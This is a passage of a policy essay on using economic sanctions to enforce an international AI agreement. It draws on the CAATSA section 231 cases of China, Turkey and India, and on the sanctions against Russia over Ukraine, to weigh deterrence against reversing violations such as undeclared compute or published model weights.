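Kleinberg's figures allow a rough estimate of the last premise. In her model, raising the record by 0.174 adds 9.4 percentage points to a threat's chance of success, or about 54 points for each full unit. If a sender has already had n threats defied, its current choice between sanctions and retreat changes its record by 1/(n + 1). In the running example a concession is worth 100, so a retreat lowers the sender's expected gain by about 54/(n + 1) in each later dispute. The irresolute sender prefers sanctions if those losses add up to more than 10, the difference between losing 20 by imposing sanctions and 10 by backing down.

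| Earlier threats that targets defied | Loss in each later dispute | Later disputes needed to justify sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 19 |

The calculation assumes that the record itself causes the success, that every later dispute matters as much as this one, and that observers weigh old and new cases equally. Peterson's finding about recent retreats suggests that observers give recent cases more weight. If so, an experienced sender would lose more from a retreat than the table implies, but would recover sooner. A sender with a short record still has much more to protect than one that has issued threats for decades.

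Sanctions may also fail to build the reputation they are meant to protect. Todd Sechser's statistical studies of threats found that following through brings few reputational benefits and considerable costs, according to the University of Virginia. *Dovish Reputation Theory* offers one explanation, which is that fighting can leave a country weary and less willing to fight again, and foreign governments can see this and lower their estimate of its resolve. The evidence includes survey experiments with the public and with members of the British Parliament, as well as case studies of the First World War and the first Iraq War. A boycott that deprived hospitals and companies of AI models could similarly tire voters.

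Imposing a sanction that the target easily survives is also risky, because it shows the sender's weakness. Peterson (2016), in *The US is more likely to impose sanctions on countries that have poor allies*, examined more than 50 years of cases and found that the United States became less likely to impose sanctions as the target's allies grew richer and better able to help. The United States may have been avoiding a public failure, or it may just have expected the sanctions not to work.

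### Resolve and reliability

Repeated coercion can give a government a reputation for resolve, which leads potential targets to concede because they expect it to carry out its threats. At the same time, it can give the government a reputation as an unreliable supplier, and customers who believe they may lose access whenever a political dispute arises find other suppliers.

In the running example, a compliant target gives in once it puts the chance of sanctions above 0.6. If a tough record raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, the target concedes. But if it has also seen the sender cut off other customers and has found substitutes that reduce its loss to 80, the threshold rises to 0.75 and it refuses, even though it finds the sender's threat more credible than before.

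The evidence for this is indirect. Hillebrand and Bervoets suggest that Russia's neighbours seem to have diversified after Moscow pressured them in the 1990s, and Kleinberg's result on trade disputes may show something similar. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that coercion needs credible assurances of restraint as well as credible threats, because a target gains nothing by conceding to a sender that will punish it anyway. Miller (2019) concludes that sanctions relief after a nonproliferation bargain should be prompt and meaningful. A coalition that sanctions an AI producer could protect its reputation as a supplier by tying the measures to a published violation and lifting them when inspectors confirm that the violation has ended.

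### The first breach of an AI agreement

A coalition formed to enforce an AI agreement would have no record of its own, so observers would judge it mostly by its response to the first breach. Kleinberg expects a sender's early actions to affect its reputation more than later ones, though she adds that observers may need several cases before they form a firm view. In the chain-store game, too, the early disputes are the ones worth fighting, provided that many remain. That condition is doubtful for AI, because there are few central producers to deter, and a government that expects the decisive developments within a few years may think it is already in one of the last disputes.

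How much observers learn also depends on which country the coalition faces. Kleinberg describes Michael Tomz's finding that investors judge a government less harshly for defaulting on its debts in hard times than for defaulting without an economic excuse. A coalition that failed to sanction the United States or China would have an obvious excuse, because the sanctions would cost it an enormous amount.

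Suppose an observer thinks the coalition is equally likely to be firm or soft. A firm coalition sanctions 90 percent of ordinary violators and a soft one 30 percent. Against a central producer, the rates fall to 30 percent and 5 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the observer's new estimate:

| What the coalition does | Chance that it is firm |
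|---|---|
| Sanctions an ordinary violator | 75% |
| Lets an ordinary violator go | 13% |
| Sanctions a central producer | 86% |
| Lets a central producer go | 42% |

These invented numbers suggest that a coalition loses much less by sparing a central producer than by sparing an ordinary violator. The claim that it must punish the United States or lose all credibility with smaller states is therefore weak. Sanctioning the United States would send an impressive signal, but Peterson found less evidence for the benefit of imposing sanctions than for the rest of the argument.

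Real observers must also decide which earlier target they resemble, as they had to when Washington sanctioned Turkey but not India for buying the same Russian missile system, the S-400. If the coalition let an American violation go, most states could treat the United States as a special case. But China would be nearly as expensive to punish, so Beijing would have good reason to expect the same leniency.

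## Sanctions laws meant to be automatic, and the S-400 purchases of Turkey and India

A government can try to make its threats believable without first building a reputation for toughness. Its legislature can pass a law that requires sanctions in response to a certain act, which takes away the president's right to back down. Drezner compares the idea to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window ought to win, because the other driver can see that he can no longer swerve.

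If a law removed the sender's choice in the running example, the target would have to treat sanctions as certain, and a compliant target would concede. As with a binding public pledge, the sender would still bear the cost of failed sanctions whenever it faced a resilient target.

Congress has passed many such laws, usually at the urging of groups concerned with a single issue such as drugs, terrorism or nuclear proliferation. Drezner attributes most of the sanctions that the United States threatened or imposed in the 1990s to these laws.

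### Two ways around the law

Drezner thinks automatic sanctions laws still leave the president in control. Most take effect only if an executive agency finds that a country has broken the standard, so officials can avoid sanctions by declining to make that finding. The Carter administration refused to call any country a "gross violator" of human rights because the label would have triggered penalties. The Clinton administration certified Mexico as a partner against drugs but denied Colombia the same status, although Drezner saw marked similarities between the two countries. Clinton complained in 1998 that automatic laws put officials under pressure to "fudge an evaluation of the facts".

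Almost every sanctions law also lets the president waive the penalty in the national interest. Presidents can use waivers to spare allies, so the sanctions still fall mainly on adversaries, who concede little.

The threat can fail even if the president seldom uses either escape. Suppose the target expects a 75 percent chance that the president will make the finding and, if he does, a 75 percent chance that he will let the sanctions stand. The chance of sanctions is then 56 percent, just below the 60 percent needed to make a compliant target give in.

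Drezner's objection is strongest when a president can avoid imposing sanctions without political damage. A president who denies an obvious fact, or signs a waiver that his own party dislikes, suffers some damage. Like an audience cost, that damage makes the threat credible if it is large enough, which depends on how the law sets out the waiver and the finding that triggers sanctions.

### Section 231 of CAATSA

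The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) became law on 2 August 2017. Section 231 is meant to cut Russia's income from arms exports by threatening its customers with sanctions. New Paradigms Forum's *Implementing CAATSA Section 231 Diplomacy*, a speech by a US official who worked on the law, describes the threat of mandatory sanctions as useful in itself.

The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* states that, from 180 days after the act became law, the president "shall impose" at least five sanctions on any person he determines has knowingly made a "significant transaction" with Russia's defence or intelligence sectors. The section does not define "significant" and sets no deadline for the determination, so a president who never makes one breaks no explicit rule.

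The sanctions come from a list of twelve, published on govinfo, the US government's document service. They include refusing export licences, blocking property, barring foreign-exchange transactions, opposing loans from international lenders, withholding export-credit support and denying visas to officers. The law sets how many measures the president must choose but lets him decide how severe they are. He could satisfy it with five mild ones, such as a vote against a development loan that a foreign arms agency never wanted, with almost no effect on either side.

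The ways out differ greatly in what the president has to certify:

| Way out | What the president must certify |
|---|---|
| Make no finding | Nothing |
| Delay, with a new certification at least every 180 days | The buyer is substantially reducing its purchases from these sectors |
| Original waiver (2017) | The waiver serves vital national security interests or helps enforcement, and Russia has made significant efforts to reduce its cyber intrusions |
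| Modified waiver (August 2018) | The waiver serves national security, the deal does not endanger alliances or American military systems, and the buyer is either cutting its reliance on Russian arms or cooperating on other critical security matters |

The original waiver depended on Russia's behaviour, which the buyer could not control. Congress loosened the terms after the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, asked for more flexibility in dealing with partners such as India. The modified waiver is also exempt from the congressional review that applies when a president uses the ordinary procedure in the U.S. Code to waive sanctions already in force.

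### Three buyers of the same system

The S-400 is a Russian long-range air defence system. China, Turkey and India all took delivery after section 231 came into effect, and the United States treated each of them differently.

| | China | Turkey | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Before the law | December 2017 | October 2018 |
| First delivery | 2018 | July 2019 | Late 2021 |
| American response | Sanctions on the military procurement department and its director, September 2018 | Removal from the F-35 programme, July 2019, and sanctions on the procurement agency, December 2020 | None under section 231 |
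| December 2026 | Keeps the system | Has offered to give it up but still has it | Has four systems, awaits a fifth and plans to buy more |

On 20 September 2018, the State Department and the Treasury sanctioned the Equipment Development Department of China's Central Military Commission and its director, Li Shangfu, over the purchase of ten Su-35 fighters in December 2017 and a first batch of S-400 equipment in 2018. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration Sanctions Chinese Entity and Its Director*, a law firm's note, records this as the first use of section 231. The State Department both made the finding and chose the penalties, as International Trade Compliance Update's *US State publishes CAATSA sanctions determination* (2018) shows.

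The department lost access to American export licences and foreign-exchange transactions under US jurisdiction. China kept the weapons, and the sanctions still appear to be in force. They also inconvenienced Washington after Li became defence minister in 2023, when Beijing cited the sanctions on him as a reason to refuse a meeting with his American counterpart.

Turkey's purchase was the hardest for Washington, because Turkey was a NATO ally and a partner in building the F-35 stealth fighter. Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia* reports that Ankara finalised the deal, worth an estimated $2.5 billion, in December 2017. A year later, Washington approved a possible $3.5 billion sale of Patriot air defences as an alternative, but Turkey went ahead. The first shipment arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later the Trump administration announced that Turkey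 was out of the F-35 programme. The Pentagon feared that operating the Russian system alongside the F-35 could help Moscow learn how to detect the aircraft.

Section 231 had nothing to do with that decision. The administration made no finding under the law for another 17 months. Then, on 14 December 2020, it sanctioned Turkey's defence procurement agency and some of its officials, mainly by refusing the agency export licences.

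India signed its contract for five systems, worth $5.43 billion, on 5 October 2018, the day the finding against China appeared in the Federal Register. The United States appears never to have announced either a finding or a waiver for India. Gupta's *India could get its fifth S-400 system from Russia early next year* reports that India received the fourth system in May or June 2026 and expects the last in January or February 2027. India used the system against Pakistan in May 2025. Its defence procurement council approved buying more on 27 March 2026, according to Prokerala's *Russia fulfilling obligations* (2026). Gupta puts the number of additional systems at five and reports that no contract has been signed yet.

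### Why Washington treated them differently

Prior notice explains the least about which buyers Washington sanctioned. From late September 2017, the State Department explained section 231 to governments around the world and formally warned those whose purchases might trigger it. Washington sanctioned China even though it had agreed to its purchases before the law existed. India had the most notice, since it signed its contract two weeks after those sanctions, yet Washington spared it.

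**Cost to the United States** fits the three cases better. Washington had restricted arms sales to China since 1989, so it lost little business by refusing licences to a Chinese military department. Sanctions on India would have threatened American arms sales and a growing defence relationship. Turkey falls between the two. Its firms made more than 900 components for the F-35, and it had planned to buy 100 of the jets. Washington gave up that partnership within days but took far longer to impose formal sanctions.

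Alliance alone gives the wrong prediction, because Turkey, a formal ally, suffered more than India, which has no alliance with Washington. The danger to the F-35 may explain why. Turkey was about to operate both the F-35 and the S-400, which raised the American stake in the dispute, while India did not fly the F-35.

India's value to the United States against China is probably the most common explanation, and it fits the modified waiver well. India could qualify by cooperating on security matters critical to the United States, while Turkey's purchase would have failed the waiver's test on American military systems. But this explanation overlaps almost completely with the harm that sanctions do to the sender, since a sender that punishes a partner loses its help, among other things.

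Congressional pressure best explains the timing. In early December 2020, both chambers passed a defence act that dealt with Turkey by name, and the administration imposed its sanctions three days after the Senate vote. Trump vetoed the act for unrelated reasons, but Congress overrode him and it became law on 1 January 2021. Its Turkey provision, which the U.S. Code prints as a note to section 231, declares the purchase a significant transaction and gives the president 30 days to impose at least five sanctions. Congress removed both of Drezner's escapes by making the finding itself and including no waiver.

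In India's case, members of Congress pushed against sanctions. Two senior senators urged President Biden to waive them in 2021, and the House voted in 2022 for a measure encouraging him to do so. Congress presumably took its positions on the two countries partly because of India's value and Turkey's behaviour, so its pressure may be more a way those causes affected the outcome than a separate cause, though three cases are too few to tell.

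The three buyers are also a biased sample, because they exclude governments that abandoned a Russian purchase. In January 2018, the State Department estimated that foreign governments had dropped several billion dollars' worth of planned or announced purchases since the law passed. If that is roughly right, section 231 worked better than its record with the S-400 suggests. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because a government may instead drop an arms deal over price or quality.

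### What the sanctions paradox predicts

China fits Drezner's model of conflict expectations. Washington sanctioned a rival at low cost to itself and won nothing.

If India counts as a friend that the United States could hurt only by hurting itself, the model would predict no sanctions attempt, and there was none over the S-400. But Drezner warned that countries like India would be difficult to code, so this match is not strong evidence for the model.

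Turkey seems to contradict the model, which predicts that an ally will make a large concession early, because it took delivery of the S-400s. One possible explanation is that Turkey, though a treaty ally, expected conflict with Washington because the two governments disagreed about American support for Kurdish forces in Syria and about the 2016 coup attempt. By 2026 relations had improved. Cyprus Mail's *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses* (2026) attributes the change largely to the rapport between Trump and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. On this reading, lower expectations of conflict made the concession possible, but it is easy to choose such an explanation once the outcome is known.

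The concession is incomplete. Trump announced on 7 July 2026 that he would lift the 2020 sanctions (Pamuk and Hayatsever 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*), but two days later Turkish officials were still describing this as a subject for talks (Hürriyet Daily News, *Defense officials*). On 1 December Trump said that Turkey had agreed to get rid of the S-400s, and Turkey's defence minister, Yaşar Güler, said that Ankara was ready to give them up. But neither government has named a recipient or a date (Hürriyet Daily News, *Trump says Türkiye willing to give up S-400s for F-35s*). Press reports mention the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan as possible recipients, and Russia wants a say in any transfer.

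If the transfer happens, Turkey will be the first of the three to give up the system, more than seven years after it arrived. The prospect of buying the F-35 will probably have done more to bring this about than section 231, because a separate 2019 law bars any sale of the aircraft to Turkey while it has the S-400. Trump plainly wants to make the sale, yet he told reporters that "we can't do that if they have the 400", so the threat still held even though he wanted to drop it.

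If the president does nothing, no sanctions are imposed under section 231, but the F-35 law keeps the aircraft in the United States. According to Jewish Insider's *Trump says Turkey has agreed to give up Russian missile-defense systems* (2026), to release the aircraft the administration must certify that Turkey no longer has the S-400s and has given assurances that it will not reacquire them. Güler wants to settle the matter before early 2027, when the Democrats take control of Congress. He evidently believes that the law and the legislators behind it matter as much as Trump's goodwill.

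The executive branch still has discretion, because the secretaries of state and defence will decide whether Turkey has really given up the systems. An administration eager to sell could accept a transfer that Turkey might later reverse. Drezner's objection about findings of fact therefore applies to lifting sanctions as well as to imposing them.

### The tariff on Indian goods

India has not always escaped punishment for buying from Russia. On 6 August 2025, Trump ordered an extra 25 percent tariff on Indian goods because India was importing Russian oil. It took effect on 27 August and raised the rate on many products to 50 percent. No law required the tariff, which Trump imposed under emergency powers. He imposed no such tariff on China, which bought more Russian crude than India did.

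The tariff undermines any claim that India's value in countering China guarantees it lenient treatment. For seven years, two administrations did not impose a penalty that one law made mandatory, and then the president imposed a harsher one that no statute required. Foreign governments trying to predict American sanctions could reasonably pay more attention to the president's current priorities than to the wording of the law.

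In February 2026, Trump removed the extra tariff as part of a trade deal, saying that India had committed to stop importing Russian oil. He also told officials to watch for a resumption. Indian officials spoke of diversifying their suppliers and avoided confirming the promise in his terms. Later that month, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariff did not authorise tariffs, so a president would need another legal basis to repeat the threat.

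Washington got more from India in six months of tariffs than in eight years of section 231, if the commitment was real. But this comparison makes tariffs look more effective than they are, because India can buy oil elsewhere, at some extra cost, much more easily than it can replace an air defence network it has just used in combat. The tariff was also one part of a broader trade negotiation in which both governments wanted other things.

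### Who certifies a violation and who may waive the response

An AI agreement with a sanctions clause would also have to settle who decides that a central AI producer has broken the rules, and whether sanctions then take effect by default. If each government makes its own finding, those with the most to lose from sanctions can avoid the issue by staying silent, as Washington did over India. A technical inspectorate would have less reason to hesitate. The agreed measures could then take effect, say, 60 days after its report unless the parties voted to stop them.

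The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same kind of default. UN sanctions were to return 30 days after a participant reported serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could not block their return with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later as designed, but Iran did not give in. Russia and China declared the move invalid, and the procedure could not make unwilling governments enforce the sanctions.

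Removing waivers altogether would be dangerous because inspectors make mistakes, and some body has to be able to stop the sanctions when they do. If inspectors wrongly reported a violation in 2 percent of annual reviews, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be about 18 percent. Both the senders and an innocent producer would then bear the full cost of sanctions.

The terms of a waiver matter more than whether one exists. Section 231's original waiver depended on Russia's conduct, so the buyer had no way to earn relief. The section's delay clause is a better model because the president must certify every 180 days that the buyer is changing its behaviour. An AI agreement could similarly let a majority of the parties, excluding the accused state, suspend sanctions for six months at a time and require them to publish their reasons. A government could still grant a friend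 a waiver, but it would have to defend the decision repeatedly and in public, which would make backing down harder.

The parties would also have to write the clause into their own laws, because national officials issue the export licences and inspect the goods. The F-35 law is a possible model. A state that supplies chipmaking equipment could make its licences for sales to a producer lapse whenever the inspectors' certificate of compliance expires. Sales would then stop unless a minister acted, so a minister could not avoid a quarrel by doing nothing.

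## Preventing a violation and reversing one

A rule that stops exports when an inspectors' certificate lapses is a threat made in advance to keep a producer from breaking the agreement. Once the producer has broken it, the same sanctions have the harder purpose of making it halt or undo the violation. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter from a 1966 book on military threats, Schelling calls a threat deterrent if it aims to prevent an act and compellent if it aims to make an opponent act, including by stopping something already under way.

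### What changes after the act

Schelling uses cars to explain the difference between preventing a violation and reversing one. A driver who parks across a road can wait, because the other driver decides whether they crash. A driver who wants a parked car to move has to drive at it, and the threat convinces no one until the driver is going too fast to stop.

A sender that wants to deter announces its sanctions and waits, while a sender that wants to compel often has to impose them and keep them in place until the target gives way. This difference matters most when sanctions are expensive. If deterrence works, the sender never pays for them, but sanctions meant to compel have to be ones it can bear for as long as the target holds out.

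A deterrent threat needs no date, since it applies whenever the target acts, but a compellent threat needs a deadline because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance. The deadline must give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no reason to hurry. A compellent demand is also harder to state, because "go back" doesn't specify how far, whereas "don't start" is clear.

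A government that shuts down a finished project also gives way publicly, whereas one that never breaks the rule doesn't have to admit that a threat stopped it. Schelling suggests that a sender can sometimes reduce the embarrassment by making its demand privately or leaving it vague. That would be awkward in an AI agreement, where the other parties would want proof that the violation had ended.

Finally, the target needs to believe that giving in will end the matter. A sender trying to deter a violation shows this every day that it leaves a law-abiding target alone, but a sender trying to reverse one has to promise that it won't make another demand. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this difficulty an "assurance dilemma", because the measures that make a threat more believable make the promise of restraint less believable. Miller cites Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya as cases in which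 Washington punished adversaries even though they had taken steps to limit their nuclear programmes.

Deterrent and compellent threats can be hard to tell apart when governments disagree about the starting point. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) discusses American threats against China over Taiwan in the 1950s, which Washington saw as protecting an existing arrangement and Beijing saw as forcing China to accept an unnatural division of the country. An AI agreement would help by setting a starting point that the producers had themselves accepted. Projects already under way when it was signed would need their own terms, because a demand to abandon them would be compellent from the first day.

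### Whether compellence is harder

Most scholars think it is. Sechser collects four explanations:

- The sender has to make the first move, which makes its threat less believable.
- A target that yields may invite further demands.
- Giving in humiliates the target.
- People resist losing something they have more strongly than they pursue something they lack.

The evidence that compellence is harder than deterrence is weaker than the theory. Sechser lists 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The target complied fully in 87 of them, or 41 percent. Pauly puts the success rate of coercion by strong states at about a third. Neither figure shows that compellence is harder, because there is no comparable rate for deterrence, where a threat that works may leave no crisis to count.

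Some of Sechser's patterns fit the theory. Threats succeeded in half of the episodes in which the sender also mobilised troops or staged manoeuvres, and in an eighth of the others, as one would expect if a compellent threat has to be set in motion. But governments that cared more about the dispute may also have been more likely to mobilise. Explicit deadlines were rare, probably because leaders wanted to keep their options open. Threats succeeded 36 percent of the time when the sender outspent the target on its armed forces, and 60 percent of the time when it didn't. Sechser argues elsewhere that a strong opponent gives the target more reason to protect its reputation by standing firm, which resembles Drezner's argument about adversaries.

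The closest comparison is the use of sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* credits them with preventing new programmes but not with stopping existing ones. Critics in a discussion published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, respond that suppliers also restricted the sale of nuclear technology from the mid-1970s, so some governments may not have pursued weapons because they couldn't buy what they needed.

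Miller's own work also qualifies the second half of the claim. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller, 2014) uses American policy towards Pakistan and Taiwan to argue that a credible threat can stop a programme already under way if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. South Korea's cancelled reprocessing plant looks like a similar case.

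Schelling gives an older example from June 1945, when French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which France meant to annex. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and the French gave in. France was an ally that depended completely on those supplies, and it had held the valley only briefly. Those conditions would be much harder to meet against a central AI producer.

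### The running example after a violation

In the running example, complying costs the target 60 and sanctions cost it 100. Suppose the forbidden project is worth 90 to the target and costs 30 to carry out. Giving it up costs the target 60 before the project starts, but 90 once it is finished, because the 30 has already been spent. If a public retreat adds 20 in embarrassment, complying costs 110, which is more than the sanctions do. The cost of complying rises even though the target's preferences haven't changed, so the result doesn't depend on the psychology of loss.

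| | Before the violation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| What complying costs the target | 60 | 110 |
| What sanctions cost the target | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of sanctions needed to make it comply | Above 0.6 | No chance is high enough |
| Chance that sanctions bring compliance | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Sender's gain from sanctions, plus the cost of backing down | 30 | 15 |
| What sanctions cost the sender | 40 | 40 |

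After the violation, the target prefers sanctions to compliance, even if it is certain the sanctions will come. The remaining 0.05 chance of compliance allows for surprises, such as the change of government that ended Israel's refusal in 1992. The sender's threat is also less credible than before, because imposing sanctions now gives it an expected payoff of −35, while backing down still gives it −10.

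The lower figure also weakens the sender's deterrent threat. The sender would have to carry out that threat after the violation, when sanctions are least likely to achieve anything, so a target that thinks ahead will compare 40 with 15 instead of 30. For the threat to be genuine, the cost of backing down would have to exceed 35 instead of 20. A target gives way more easily before a violation, but the sender can't rely on the hope of reversing one to make its threat believable.

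### The SWIFT threat in 2014

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions in steps. Drezner writes in *Lose-Lose*, a chapter about the economic side of the war, that Russia did not withdraw and if anything escalated the fighting in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. Officials from the Obama administration have since argued that a further threat did work, and that Russia stopped where it did because it feared losing its banks' access to SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions.

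Drezner finds it hard to verify the claim that the SWIFT threat deterred Russia, and adds that any deterrent effect didn't last. A historian would need to know that Putin had planned to go further and that the threat changed his mind. Schelling saw the same problem with Western Europe, where nobody could be sure that NATO had deterred Moscow because Moscow never had to agree that it had.

The 2022 invasion doesn't disprove the claim either. Russia spent the years in between making itself less vulnerable to sanctions, so a threat that worked in 2014 could have failed by 2022. The invasion does suggest that a sender can't reuse a deterrent threat indefinitely, because the target has time to prepare.

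### The threat before the invasion of Ukraine

By the autumn of 2021, American intelligence had confirmed that Putin meant to widen the war. In December a senior official said the United States and its European allies had a plan to do "significant, severe harm" to Russia's economy (Defense One, 2021). Asked about military force, the official said the strategy would focus on sanctions and support for Ukraine's army and the NATO allies. President Biden also warned Putin directly by video.

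On 25 January 2022 two U.S. officials briefed reporters on the measures Russia could face if it invaded Ukraine. The title of the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia Ukraine Economic Deterrence* (2022) calls these measures deterrence. The new sanctions would hit larger banks and state companies than the 2014 sanctions had, and Global Compliance News' *Senior Biden Administration Officials Discuss Potential Additional Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2022) adds that the officials threatened "novel" export controls. Fox Business' *Biden administration weighing 'severe' Russia sanctions in case of Ukraine invasion* reports that Washington would "start at the top of the escalation ladder".

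The message reached Moscow. The Russian state news agency TASS reported it the same day in *Conflict in Ukraine to impair Russia's defense, aerospace sectors, US official warns* (2022), naming the two industries the controls would affect. Drezner also reports that Russian officials warned Putin a month before the war that sanctions would be severe.

The warnings were fairly specific about the kind of measure and its speed, but they didn't cover everything. Russia had moved assets out of the United States but was not ready for European governments to join in freezing about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. It also did not expect hundreds of Western companies to leave. Announcing the freeze in advance might have made the threat more frightening, but it would also have given Russia time to move the money.

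Drezner offers three main reasons why the threat failed, and each corresponds to a different number in the running example.

Control of Ukraine was Putin's top strategic priority, and he thought his chance to regain it was slipping away. Drezner considers this the most obvious reason the threat of sanctions failed, and doubts that any purely economic threat would have deterred him.

**The target's expected loss.** Since 2014 Russia had built up reserves of more than $600 billion, borrowed less abroad and moved trade towards China. Putin and many outside experts believed in these defences, which later proved weaker than they looked. Europe's dependence on Russian energy also made Putin think he could hit back harder.

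**The chance of sanctions.** President Macron called for a separate European dialogue with Moscow, and Chancellor Scholz wavered over suspending the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline. The allies were in fact coordinating closely, but they could hardly prove it to Moscow without revealing their plans.

A clearer European commitment might have helped if Putin mainly misjudged the other two factors, but better signalling would have changed nothing if his stake in Ukraine was decisive. Drezner's argument that the stake was decisive seems stronger, since Putin invaded after his own officials had told him what it would cost.

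On 24 March 2022 Biden told reporters that "sanctions never deter" and that he had not said they would. Fox News' *Biden insists Russia sanctions never meant to deter Putin from invading Ukraine* contrasts this with Vice President Harris's earlier statement that deterrence had always been their purpose. Daleep Singh, a Biden adviser, had also said that "the best sanctions are the ones that never have to get used". Biden's account is hard to reconcile with what his administration said before the invasion.

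For a few weeks Western officials hoped the sanctions might make Putin stop the war. The rouble fell from 75 to 143 per dollar by 3 March, and the central bank raised its interest rate above 20 percent. The sanctions were harsher than Russia had expected, which is one of the conditions under which imposed sanctions are supposed to work. Russia fought on, and its economy shrank by about 2 percent that year instead of the predicted 10 to 15.

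A sanctions threat might have prevented the invasion even though the real sanctions didn't end it. In the running example, a target that breaks the rules because it puts the chance of sanctions at 0.5 would have obeyed if it had been certain of them. After the violation, its stake is 110 and it holds out. The failure to reverse the invasion is therefore weak evidence of why deterrence failed.

### AI violations that a state can and can't undo

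Schelling notes that if an act is "once-for-all" and the opponent can't withdraw it, a failure of deterrence is final. If the act takes time, the sender can still show that it meant its threat. Violations of an AI agreement would fall at different points between these extremes.

| Violation | What a sender can still demand | What no demand can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished training run | Stop the run, delete the partly trained model and let inspectors monitor the chips | What the developers have learned |
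| Undeclared computing capacity | Declare it, admit inspectors, and shut down or hand over the chips | Models already trained on it |
| Trained model that its owner can copy | Delete it, or limit its use and open the data centres that run it | Certainty that no copy survives |
| Published weights | Stop further releases and accept stricter limits on the next model | The copies that others have downloaded |

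An **unfinished training run** offers the best chance of reversal. If the producer in the example has spent half of its 30, it loses 75 by abandoning the project, or 95 if it is also embarrassed by a public retreat. Both are less than the 100 it would lose to sanctions, so a believable threat could still work. The threat would work more easily if the producer could present the halt as a routine pause. The sender has to act quickly, since a run may finish within months. The halt also has to last, and Schelling advises a sender that needs lasting compliance to take a pledge or use a threat it can repeat. Chips under an inspector's seal might serve as the pledge.

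**Undeclared computing capacity** is easier to deal with than a model because nobody can copy a building full of chips. The sender can also let a producer that declares the site and admits inspectors go on using it for permitted work, so complying may cost the producer much less than 60. The danger here is what Schelling calls salami tactics, breaking a rule in steps too small to justify a response. A producer might exceed the limit slightly, blame a measurement error if anyone objects, and exceed it by more the following year. A coalition that had prepared only a severe sanction would probably ignore each step, so it would also need mild penalties for small excesses.

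A producer that has trained a model can delete the weights in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Iraq shows what can happen when nobody can observe compliance. According to Drezner, Saddam Hussein's government had ended its banned weapons programmes during the 1990s, but it didn't want its neighbours to know and never proved it. Washington lost faith in the sanctions and invaded. A producer that really deleted a model might not be believed either, so it would have less reason to delete it. The demand may therefore have to shift from deleting the model to limiting its use. Running a powerful model for many users takes a lot of chips, and inspectors can visit the data centres that hold them.

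**Published weights** cannot be recalled, because even a government that wanted to comply could not retrieve the files from strangers' computers. A company might also have released them without the government's approval. In the running example, the gain from successful sanctions falls to zero, so the sender compares 10 with 40.

Deterrence matters most for the violations at the bottom of the table, but the hope of reversing them adds least to the threat's credibility. One answer is to threaten sanctions for an earlier step, such as hiding a data centre or starting a training run above the agreed limit. The United States did something similar when it opposed South Korea's purchase of the reprocessing plant instead of waiting for a bomb. But earlier triggers are more ambiguous and would bring more false alarms and disputes over small excesses.

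### Sanctions that no longer aim at reversal

Even if a violation is permanent, sanctions can deny the violator resources for its next step. By the spring of 2022, American and European officials were describing the sanctions on Russia this way. Drezner thinks denial worked best on precision machine tools and semiconductors, which Russia could no longer import in the quantities it wanted. But Russia got some of them through third countries, and it obtained drone technology from Iran and artillery from North Korea. Denial hampered its war effort without crippling it. Drezner (2026), in *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, considers denial rarely possible, with a partial exception for goods that have a monopoly supplier. Parts of the AI supply chain fit that exception, so sanctions might slow a violator's next model even though they couldn't recover a model it had already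 built.

Sanctions imposed after a violation may also deter other governments, for the reputational reasons already described. Drezner rates this effect in his slides as very difficult to prove and unclear for great powers.

These gains matter even before a violation, because they give the sender a reason to carry out a threat that won't reverse anything. In the running example, after the violation, the hope of reversal is worth 5 to the sender, and it would lose 10 by backing down. If backing down would also lose it 15 in later disputes, as in the earlier section on reputation, the total is 30. If denial is worth more than 10, the total passes 40 and the threat is genuine. A target that understands this knows it will lose 100 if it breaks the rules and 60 if it obeys, so it obeys.

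A sender that gains from weakening the target has a reason to keep up the pressure whatever the target does. Two months after the invasion, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that the United States wanted to see Russia weakened. If the target in the example expects to lose more than 40 to sanctions even when it obeys, its total loss from obeying is more than 100, and it does better to break the rules.

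China is already close to this position, since the United States restricts its access to advanced chips for reasons unrelated to an AI agreement. Those restrictions leave the United States with less to threaten and China with less reason to expect relief. To deter a Chinese violation, the parties would have to reserve a further measure for that purpose alone, or offer to lift some of the existing controls for as long as China complied.

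## Brinkmanship between economies that depend on each other

The most costly economic threat one major power can make against another is to end all trade between them. Suppose that in the running example such a rupture would cost each side 400. Even if the sender were certain that a rupture would make the target concede, it would lose 400 to gain 100 and avoid the loss of 10 from backing down. It will therefore never choose a rupture, and the target knows this.

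Complying costs the target 60 and a rupture would cost it 400, so it would still comply if it put the chance of a rupture above 15 percent. A sender that won't break off trade deliberately therefore needs a way to create a real chance that trade will break down anyway.

### Leaving something to chance

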